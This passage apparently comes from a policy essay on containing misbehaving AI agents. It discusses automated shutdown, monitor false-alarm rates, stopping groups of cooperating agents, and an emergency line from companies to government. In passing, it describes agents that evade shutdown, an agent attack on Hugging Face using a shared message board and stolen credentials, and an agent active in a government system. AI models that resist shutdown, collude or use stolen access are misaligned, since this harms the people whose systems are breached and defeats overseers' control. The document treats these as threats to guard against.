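Even a quick human response can be too slow to stop an agent that is already misbehaving. Software can stop an agent within seconds of an alert, but only if the shutdown works, and OpenAI's failed on 20 September. A company has to test its shutdown regularly, including with agents that try to get around it, and each test interrupts real work.

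False alarms waste much less work if the software stops only the agent that looks suspicious, instead of a whole training run with thousands of agents. If monitors wrongly flag one agent run in a thousand, the company loses about a thousandth of its agents' work, and staff can restart most of those runs the same day.

Stopping a single agent may not be enough when agents cooperate. Stopping the first agent in the attack on Hugging Face would have left hundreds of others with the same message board and the same stolen credentials. A reasonable rule would be to stop one agent after one alert and the whole group after several related alerts. Someone would still have to choose the number of alerts, and would set it too high if every stop led to complaints from the research teams.

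### A standing line to government

Companies and governments could also agree in advance on whom to call. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office after OpenAI's email. In nine days, capabilities grow by about 5 percent at the measured rate, and by 23 percent if they double every 30 days. Nine days is far too long at any rate of growth if an agent is still active in a government system.

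The number of calls would be manageable. If five companies each raised 12 alarms a year, as in the middle row of the table, officials would get 60 calls a year, or about one a week, and 10 of them would be about a real danger. The government would need people on duty at all hours who can understand a test result and have the authority to wake a minister.

The larger drawbacks are legal and political. As with written incident reports, a company's lawyers may want to approve each call first, which would cause the delay the call is meant to avoid. Officials could leak a result that moves share prices or reveals to competitors what is now possible. They could also overreact to an unconfirmed score, and a company whose release was stopped over a false alarm would be slower to call the next time. Governments could reduce these risks by promising not to use a first call as evidence of wrongdoing,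 and by agreeing with companies in advance on what officials will do with an unconfirmed warning.
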